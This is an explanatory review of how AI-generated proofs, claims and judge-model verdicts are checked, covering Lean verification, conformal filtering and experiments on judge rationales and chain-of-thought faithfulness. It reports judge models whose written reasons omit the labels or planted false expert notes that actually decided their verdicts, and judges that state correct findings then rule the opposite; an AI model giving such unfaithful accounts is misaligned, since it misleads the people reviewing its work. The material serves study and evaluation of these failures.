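Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The statement means that for any whole number of tablets, if the number is at most 2, then 5 times the number is at most 10. `omega` is a tool that searches for proofs in arithmetic and passes what it finds to the kernel. If a bug in `omega` produced a wrong proof, the kernel would reject it. The kernel would also reject a wrong proof from a language model, which may guess or fail many times before it finds steps that work.

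This makes it possible to rely on proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. That proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the statement a reviewer has to read is still about one line long.

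The kernel itself can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, an error that could let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Running the proof through several independently written checkers reduces this risk. Lean's published timeline lists a public benchmark of such checkers, the Lean Kernel Arena.

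### Whether the statement matches the claim

Lean does not check the numbers 5 and 10 against the leaflet. If the tablets actually contain 10 mg, the theorem above is still true, but a patient who takes two exceeds the maximum. A mistake in the condition can also leave a theorem that applies to no cases. If the condition were `tablets < 0`, no whole number would meet it, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, including that the dose is at most 1 mg.

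On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but according to Xena, the three withdrawn ones did not.

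Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is right, because the code may not cover the paper's main theorem. In a passage of the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems.

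Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and reported in November that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release. At a minimum, a reviewer can compile the code with their own copy of Lean. They can also use the command `#print axioms` to list the assumptions behind a theorem, since Lean lets an author add assumptions without proof or fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`. The reviewer then has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, because an author can give a familiar word an unusual meaning.

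Comparing a formal statement with the informal one is still far less work than checking the argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release from August 2026, with 249 pages on ten results and a Lean proof for each. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions as roughly $2,000. Finding proofs has become cheap, but the comparison still takes a person who knows both Lean and the subject.

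Proofs about software need the same careful reading. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, as Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They build on fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes. A proof can cover all inputs up to a limit, not just the ones a test tries.

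EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on inputs under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is a strong result, but it is much narrower than a proof that the libraries are free of bugs. A library could still return wrong answers, and the proofs don't cover functions that the test programs never call.

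Most claims that a verification system scores are not in a form that Lean could check. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a checkable claim needs a fixed population, time period and measure, among other things. "Zelmorin lowers blood pressure" omits the patients, the size of the effect and the time period. None of the 121 works in the survey formally specifies how to turn an everyday claim into a checkable one. Even a precise version of the Zelmorin claim would depend on trial data, which no proof can supply, so the best available guarantee for such claims is statistical.

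### How conformal filtering sets its threshold

Conformal filtering starts from claims that already have scores, and it works with any scoring method. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, apply it to whole answers as follows:

1. Collect *n* calibration answers, split them into claims, score each claim and label it as supported or unsupported.
2. For each answer *i*, find *V_i*, the highest score of any unsupported claim in it. If every claim is supported, set *V_i* to minus infinity.
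3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the *n* values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In every new answer, remove the claims that score at or below the threshold.

*V_i* is the lowest filter threshold that removes all unsupported claims from answer *i*.

With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest value. Suppose the threshold is 0.86. The filter then keeps the zelmorin claims about blood pressure (0.97), dose (0.91) and food (0.88), and removes those about grapefruit juice (0.62) and pregnancy (0.35).

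The guarantee follows from a counting argument. A new answer also has a value *V*, although nobody knows it. If the new answer is like a random draw from the same pile as the 99 others, its *V* is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, *V* is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every unsupported claim. The argument requires what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information.

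The argument holds even if the scores are random, but the threshold would then have to be so high that hardly any claims survived. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled answers, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the only safe course is to remove every claim.

### What the 90% refers to

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of new answers will contain no unsupported claim after filtering. This doesn't mean that each remaining claim has a 90% chance of being true. The claim that zelmorin can be taken with or without food passed the filter, although its cited passage is about a glass of water. If the leaflet has nothing else on the subject, this answer is one of the failures that the guarantee allows.

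The average also covers possible calibration sets, and a different 99 answers would have given a different threshold. Across such thresholds, the long-run success rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a particular system could easily have a long-run success rate of 87%.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, acknowledge that guarantees of this kind are natural for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, but less informative about an individual case. A hospital can use the 90% figure to choose a checker, but a doctor reviewing a single answer about a pregnant patient learns much less from it, and the figure may not hold for questions about pregnancy.

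In practice, a single threshold can protect readers least on the answers most likely to contain false claims. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, applied one to medical answers written mainly by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, aiming for 80% of answers to be free of false claims after filtering. The share was 84% in the group with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% in the group with the highest.

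The guarantee also covers only what the labels record, which may be support rather than truth.

### Cases harder than the calibration set

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly it fails for a method that flags suspicious citations for a person to review. The method uses AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge support, to score citations that people have labelled as unsupported, then applies the same formula to those scores to choose a threshold. It flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, the method should catch at least 90% of them.

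The threshold caught 90% on held-out examples from the same source, a set of questions about research papers. The rounding and the "+1" in the formula mattered for small samples. With 25 calibration examples, the threshold caught 92% with this correction and 85% without it.

But these unsupported citations were easy to spot. Each paired a claim with an unrelated passage from the right paper, and AttrScore-3B gave them an average score of only 0.20. Goo and colleagues then tried the same threshold on SciFact, a set of scientific claims where the unsupporting passages are on topic. These harder cases scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold caught only 37% of them instead of 90%. A threshold set to catch 98% caught 61%.

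The formula worked correctly in both tests, but the second test broke its assumption. Recalibrating on the harder cases restored the guarantee, but it also sent more citations to a person. Realistic errors probably resemble the harder cases more, because a language model that cites the wrong passage usually picks one on the right subject.

Labels from another model are a poor substitute for human ones here. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same texts, written by Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the checker. In pairwise comparisons of three of the checkers, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other flagged. A threshold calibrated on one checker's labels would mostly guarantee agreement with that checker.

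A reviewer can't tell from a single output whether the calibration cases were similar enough. The operator can test this by having people label a fresh sample of citations, including ones the system did not flag. If the sample contains 50 unsupported citations, a threshold with a true catch rate of 90% should have flagged about 45. If it flagged only 35, the guarantee almost certainly no longer holds. Checking only the flagged citations would not reveal this, because the unsupported citations that the system missed are among the unflagged ones.

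### Answers that disappear

A filter can also meet its guarantee by removing nearly everything. Rehman and Yeh tested GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B on three public question sets, and the models searched Wikipedia for evidence. The table gives their results for a 95% target.

| Model | Question set | Questions with any answer left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported | Answers fully supported without filtering |
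|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% | 67% |

For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, only 17% of questions had any answer left, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. This is consistent with the 95% guarantee because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims and counts as a success. With the 83% of empty answers included, the success rate is about 98%. The guarantee doesn't apply to the non-empty answers alone, so a user who sees one and assumes it has a 95% chance of being fully supported is too optimistic.

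Part of this loss comes from the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh used 30 answers at a time, and for a 95% target the formula picks the largest of the 30 values. One unsupported claim with a very high score therefore sets the threshold for every future answer. With a 90% target, GPT-6 Luna still had at least one claim left to show on 51% of the same questions.

The scores were also crude because they measured how similar a claim's wording was to the retrieved passages, and a false claim on the right topic can score highly. Better scores would separate true claims from false ones more reliably, so fewer claims would have to be removed. Each model also labelled the support for its own claims, so "fully supported" in the table means supported according to the model that wrote the answer.

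### Keeping more of the answer

Noh and colleagues address both problems, uneven protection and lost answers, with a method called MACI. It sorts questions into groups. Medical questions, for example, are grouped by whether they ask for information, an interpretation or advice on what to do. Each group gets its own threshold, set from its own calibration answers, so the guarantee holds within each group instead of only overall.

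MACI also changes the quantity that the threshold applies to. Mohri and Hashimoto's original 2024 method uses only the highest-scoring false claim in each calibration answer, so one badly scored claim can have a large effect. MACI multiplies the scores of an answer's claims together, from highest to lowest, and keeps claims for as long as the product stays above the threshold. For zelmorin, the running product is 0.97, then 0.88, 0.78, 0.48 and 0.17, so a threshold of 0.75 would keep three claims. The full method adds a small random element at the boundary so that it meets the target exactly. Each claim's score is a weighted average of scores from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3.

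With a 90% target on the medical answers, MACI kept 50% of claims and the original method kept 2%. MACI also raised the highest-risk group from 73% to its 80% target. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On questions written by experts, MACI kept 15% of claims at the 90% target and the original method kept 13%. Since MACI changes the groups, the rule and the scores together, the improvement can't all be due to separate thresholds. In the researchers' comparisons, combining several models also helped keep more claims.

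Separate thresholds need more labelled data. If an operator divides 99 calibration answers evenly among nine groups, each group has 11, which is too few for a 95% target. Each group's guarantee is still only an average over that group, so a question about pregnancy in a general medical advice group could have a much higher risk than the group's figure.

Prinster and colleagues instead limit the average share of false claims among those kept, which is a looser target than limiting the chance that an answer contains any. An answer with 20 claims can then keep one or two false ones without missing a 10% target. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter. If the top-scoring claim of five is the only false one, removing the bottom three raises the share from 20% to 50%. The method therefore starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping before the estimated share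 exceeds the target. On medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, it met its targets and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. The mathematical guarantee needs extra conditions, including that the chosen threshold doesn't change much when one calibration example is replaced.

These guarantees still depend on the calibration cases being similar to the new ones. When Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones with an 80% target, 65–77% of answers in each risk group were free of false claims. They then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones, based on features such as length and the consistency of resampled answers, which raised the range to 75–84%. The correction worked better with a 90% target, but the share of claims kept in the medium-risk group fell from 55% to 27%. It needs no new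 labels, so it can't detect when claims that look the same as before have become wrong more often.

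## Experiments on the reasons a judge model gives for its score

A conformal threshold's guarantee holds even if the reasons a judge model writes are unrelated to its scores. Researchers test whether the two are connected by changing one thing in the judge model's input, rerunning the model, and comparing the verdicts and reasons from the two runs.

Most of these experiments have the judge model pick the better of two answers, because a changed pick is easier to count than a small change in a score. The same models also score single claims, but the exact figures from these experiments may not apply to those scores.

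### Swapping a label between two answers

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a question with two answers, and keep their wording and order fixed.
2. Attach an irrelevant label to each answer, for example that answer 1 dates from 2025 and answer 2 from 1950. Ask the judge model which answer is better and why.
3. Swap the labels and ask again.
4. Repeat this for many pairs. Count the verdicts that change and the rationales that mention the label.

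When random sampling is off and only the label in the prompt changes, the label almost certainly causes any change in the verdict.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge* (2025). On 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions, GPT-4o chose answer 1 in 72 pairs when it was labelled with the newer date and in 42 when it was labelled with the older one. No rationale from either model mentioned a label. The reasons given were qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

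Some of the same researchers then ran a larger version, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of short stories. The labels gave the date, the type of source, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The table shows some of the results, and a positive shift favours the label named first.

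| Judge model | Labels | Material | Shift in points | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New, old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated, uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | New, old | Factual answers | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New, old | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | New, old | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black, White author | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
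| Qwen3 235B | Black, White author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is the most extreme case. None of its 200 rationales for the dated stories mentioned the date, although the date decided most of the verdicts.

Models that mentioned a label more often were not less biased by it. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in about half of their rationales on factual answers, yet their scores shifted about as much as those of Llama, which never mentioned it. They also often mentioned the author's ethnicity when it made no consistent difference to their scores. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether a label affected a score by checking whether the rationale mentions it.

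The paper's text defines the shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its table captions define it as the difference in how often the judge model picks the first answer. The tables must contain the difference, because some of their values are negative and a share can't be negative.

The two measures can be far apart, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the difference. GPT-4o's 72 and 42 picks in the earlier study differ by 30 points, but anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have changed. A shift of 71 points therefore means at least 71 of 100 verdicts changed. The near-zero shifts for gender and ethnicity show that the judges had no consistent preference, but individual verdicts may still have changed.

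Both studies asked for the choice first and the reason second, so these results don't apply directly to judge models that write out their reasons before deciding.

### When a rationale leaves something out

One objection is that a rationale can omit the label and still be true. Suppose answer 1 is more detailed and answer 2 is clearer. The judge model picks answer 1 for its detail when that answer has the newer date, and answer 2 for its clarity when the dates are swapped. Both rationales describe the answers correctly, and both qualities may have counted in the decision. The answers were just close enough for the date to decide between them.

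The objection is right, and it limits what a label swap can show. If the verdict changes, the rationale is incomplete, because answer 1 was just as detailed in both runs and its detail alone can't explain why it won once and lost once. But the change doesn't show that the detail had no effect. To show that a stated reason is false, researchers would have to check it against the answers or compare the two rationales. If answer 1 is more accurate according to one rationale and answer 2 is more accurate according to the other, at least one rationale is wrong. Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions of the label but not contradictions like this.

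An incomplete rationale can still seriously mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who checks whether answer 1 is more detailed will find that it is and will probably trust the verdict more, without learning that a different date would have reversed it.

### Newer judges and a misleading note

The judge models in those two studies date from 2024 and 2025. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3 235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. Each judge reviewed work by an AI agent, such as moving records to a new database, and could check the facts by running code and inspecting the result.

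The researchers ran each case three times without a note and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. Even a hedged remark from someone who had only skimmed the work overturned about 10%.

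An expert's opinion is more relevant than a date, and giving it some weight would be sensible if the judges had no way to check it, but they could check it and often did. In 67% of the correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 abandoned, and 75% of those that Opus 4.7 abandoned, the judge investigated much as before, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then ruled the other way. The two open models more often invented evidence or requirements, or stopped at the first evidence that agreed with the note. Three language models classified these cases by majority vote, so the percentages are approximate.

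These cases partly answer the objection about omissions. When a judge states the right findings and then overrides them, its reasons are true but don't fit its verdict, and a careful reader can notice the mismatch. When it invents evidence, a stated reason is false, and a reviewer can find out only by checking it. A judge that stops checking early is the hardest to catch, because everything it wrote may be true and the text doesn't show which check it skipped.

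The more steps the Claude judges took in an investigation, the more often they followed the note, although the correlation was weak. This may be because difficult cases take longer and also make the judges easier to sway.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found a similar gap between evidence and verdict without any misleading note. The judges assessed 150 claims labelled in a fact-checking dataset as having conflicting evidence, and "conflicting" was one of the available verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra still labelled 44 of the claims supported or refuted, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 45. When Xu showed them the same evidence again and asked only whether it pointed both ways, they identified the conflict in 66% and 62% of these cases, respectively.

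Xu also had the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. They gave fewer one-sided verdicts, 27 and 33, but in about two thirds of these the judge's list included evidence against its verdict. A reviewer can find these cases by comparing the list with the verdict. They aren't always mistakes, since the opposing evidence may be weak. Xu did not complete a planned human check of the dataset's labels.

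The most recent test of irrelevant cues is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). Its judges include two Claude models (Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Qwen3.8 27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with a cue. If those shares are 3% and 12%, the cue accounts for about 9 percentage points.

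These 2026 judges hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, whereas earlier models were well known for doing so. They were also less biased than typed decision models, a newer type that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. But the same prompts misled both kinds of judge. The study measured verdicts but not whether the rationales mentioned the cues, so it covers only half of the label-swap experiment. It is still unclear how often the newest judges leave out a cue that affected their verdicts.

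### Fixing the evidence before the score

A rationale written after the verdict may leave out what decided it. One remedy is to make the judge model commit to its evidence before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on five small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. Each judge compared two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right answer was a tie.

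The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The judges saw them in five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the correct labels. For the paraphrases, this just means the original assignment.
- **Flip:** the labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

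Tapwal and colleagues first looked at cases where a judge gave the same verdict with and without misleading labels. The explanations still changed a great deal. On a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (the greatest possible difference), the average change for each of the five judges was between 0.75 and 0.81.

Those values are hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, two unrelated texts would score about 0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be more alike than unrelated texts. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

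New wording is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. A person who explains a decision twice may also use different words or pick a different true reason. The new wording also often had little to do with the labels. For three of the judges, at most 10% of the explanations leaned towards the label's description, although for Mistral about 43% did. A reviewer can conclude that the same verdict could easily have come with other reasons.

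The remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judge model's work into three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with an exact quotation or reference for each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes become final, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the judge writes a justification that refers to the notes.

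In the zelmorin example, the judge would have to quote the leaflet's sentence about a glass of water before scoring the claim about food.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with a direct verdict and with a prompt that lists the same four criteria but doesn't fix any evidence. The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
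| Pairs called a tie without labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised after the correct labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the padding, for example by praising detail | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

The gains are large, but the criteria alone didn't produce them. With padded summaries, listing criteria without fixing the evidence made the judges more biased than asking them for a direct verdict did.

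But these measurements show how stable a judge's verdicts are under cues, not whether its reasons are faithful. A judge that called every pair a tie would be stable whatever reasons it wrote. The evidence-first judges did call most pairs a tie, which was correct for paraphrases but left little for the labels to change. Pairs that differ in quality would be a harder test.

The judge also still had the summaries and their labels in its prompt while it scored, so it may not have followed the instruction to use only the notes. To test this, researchers would have to edit the notes and check whether the scores change accordingly. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They describe stability under cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, but it isn't necessary for faithfulness in the strict sense. A judge that favoured experts and openly gave that as its reason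 would be faithful but not stable.

Brown and colleagues tried a related remedy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge had to work out the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each one, and pass the work only if it had evidence for all of them. This reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned by the false note only slightly, from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable lowered the share to 5%. But the note had also corrected 30% of the judge's wrong verdicts, and the warning reduced that to 12%.

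This isn't an exact replication, because the judge worked through a checklist instead of finalising notes in a separate step. Still, evidence-first scoring will probably help less with a judge like Sonnet 4.6, which usually finds the right evidence and then disregards it when scoring.

### The probability of the verdict token

As the near-certain verdicts of GPT-4.1-mini suggested, a verdict's probability says little about how close the decision was if the judge model has already written its reasons. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula for a yes-or-no verdict:

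p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

If tokens that mean yes have a total probability of 0.60 and tokens that mean no have 0.15, the result is 0.80.

These probabilities depend on the reasons already written. The chance that the model would label a claim as supported, before it has written anything, is a sum over all the reasons *r* that it might write:

P(supported) = Σ P(r) × P(supported | r)

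The verdict token's probability is only the last factor, for the one set of reasons the model happened to write. Suppose a judge writes reasons supporting the claim about zelmorin and grapefruit juice in six runs out of ten and reasons against it in the other four, and that each set of reasons makes the matching verdict almost certain. The chance of "supported" is then 0.6, but each run shows a probability close to 1 for whichever verdict it reached. An operator could estimate the 0.6 by running the judge many times.

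Xu's measurements fit this explanation. In 279 responses from GPT-OSS-120B, the verdict's median probability was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of them, the judge gave a one-sided verdict on evidence that the dataset labels as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. A probability of 0.999 after a written analysis therefore doesn't mean the decision was clear-cut, or that no other verdict came up in the analysis.

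Reading the probability before the judge has written anything avoids this problem, but the judge's first token may not be a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. For those pairs, a verdict read from the first token usually favoured the answer shown first. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed the first-token verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict given after the judge finished writing.

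The judges' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in most tests, so this method mainly misleads people measuring a judge's bias. A reviewer who sees a probability next to a verdict should ask whether the system measured the probability before or after the judge gave its reasons.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Another way to test a judge model's reasons is to compare them with people's reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which experts had compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. The judge model listed its five main reasons before giving its verdict, and another model matched them with the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so one vague remark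 couldn't count several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred answer B, and their four reasons included that answer A leaves out the name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose B. The reasons from o3 matched three of the experts' four, including the length and the missing name, but those from o3-mini matched none. It credited B with using emoji and with stating that its slogans were under 100 characters, but did not check the length of either answer. Both models would get full marks on a test of verdicts alone.

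Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best reached only about 0.4. They use "deceptive alignment" to mean right verdicts with wrong reasons. The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, and their experiment provides no evidence of that.

Whether 0.4 is a low result depends on how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would also give. Human judgments are not a very stable standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that on difficult comparisons, human judges were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge model also gets no credit for a good reason that the experts didn't think of.

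In the same study, Wang and colleagues found that training a judge model can make its reasons worse. When they rewarded a Qwen3 model only for correct verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward required both a correct verdict and correct reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved. On a difficult set of comparisons, the larger of two models trained this way got 82.0% right, compared with 75.7% for the version trained on verdicts alone.

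Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EnGRICH* that verdicts alone are a weak training signal because, with only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily reach the right one with an unreliable critique, which training then reinforces. Their method learns from 12,000 human critiques which points a good critique should cover, and applies this to 48,000 comparisons that have only a verdict. It beat the Qwen team's method on seven test sets, although that method could use only the comparisons with human critiques.

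Rationale consistency measures whether a judge gives reasons that people would give, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A model could learn to write the experts' reasons and still base its verdict on something else. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons. The model began to give verdicts that did not fit its reasons, even though it wrote the reasons first.

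### Changing what an explanation names

People often want an explanation so that they can change the outcome. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested whether changing exactly the facts that an explanation names would reverse a denial. Fixed rules made the decision and a language model only explained it, so the test doesn't measure faithfulness to the model's own computation. But because the rules are exact, a program can work out the correct answer.

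In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. The explanation from Gemma 4 12B was that the assets exceed the limit, which is one of the actual grounds for the denial. But if the family reduces its assets below the limit and applies again, it will be denied again because of the home.

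To run the test, a second language model extracts the facts that an explanation gives as reasons. A program then tries every possible change to those facts while keeping everything else the same, including the person's request. The explanation passes if at least one change leads to approval, which can happen only if the explanation names at least one changeable fact from every independent ground for the denial. In six of the seven rule systems, when a denial had several grounds, an explanation that named only one almost never passed.

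The study covered 20 models. On denials that could have several grounds, the five strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time. Open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23% to 70% of the time. On denials with four or more independent grounds, the average pass rate of the five strongest models fell to 84%.

On these denials, checking whether the stated reasons were correct separated passing explanations from failing ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). The judge model GPT-6 Luna did little better when asked whether the reasons were true. It gave 84% of the explanations one of the top two ratings, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.62. When asked whether changing the named facts would lead to approval, it reached 0.97. Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67 on that question, so the choice of judge also matters.

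An explanation can pass the test without giving good advice, because it passes if any change to the facts it names leads to approval, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar V also made the changes that three smaller open models proposed, and 17% to 21% of their explanations led to approval, although 25% to 34% had passed the test. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the pass rate of each of the 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

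This is the most concrete reply to the objection about omissions, since an explanation can fail the person who relies on it even when every stated reason is true and relevant. A reviewer of a claim score has no exact rules to consult but can try the same thing by hand, correcting the problems the rationale lists, resubmitting the claim, and checking whether the score rises. If it stays low, the first rationale probably left out something that mattered.

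## Experiments on longer reasoning traces

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), that a judge model writes before its score can run to thousands of tokens. It often reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a position paper, reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them present the traces as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

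### Validity, influence and disclosure

The claim that zelmorin is safe during pregnancy scored 0.35. Suppose the judge model had first written out its reason as a full trace. This trace can have three properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Each step follows from the source and the earlier steps, and the answer follows from the steps | Check the derivation |
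| Influence | The steps affected the answer | Edit or cut the trace and see whether the answer changes |
| Disclosure | The trace mentions everything that affected the answer | Plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it |

Influence and disclosure are both parts of faithfulness, and a valid trace can lack either. The model may have settled on a low score before writing the pregnancy trace, in which case the steps had no influence. Or a note in the prompt may have lowered the score without appearing in the trace.

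### Right answers from invalid traces

A person needs a long time to check every step of an ordinary trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) automates the check by using artificial grade-school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each calculation needs, so it can check a solution step by step.

The researchers trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on valid solutions only. The training problems needed up to 15 operations and the test problems up to 23. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

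About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no arithmetic errors or undefined terms. Nearly all of these had a step that used the wrong inputs. In one of the paper's problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the intestine). The number of organs per manatee is the glands plus the ilea, or 21 + 18 = 39. A reviewer who checks only the sums would miss the mistake in a trace that adds the manatees to the ilea, because that also gives 39.

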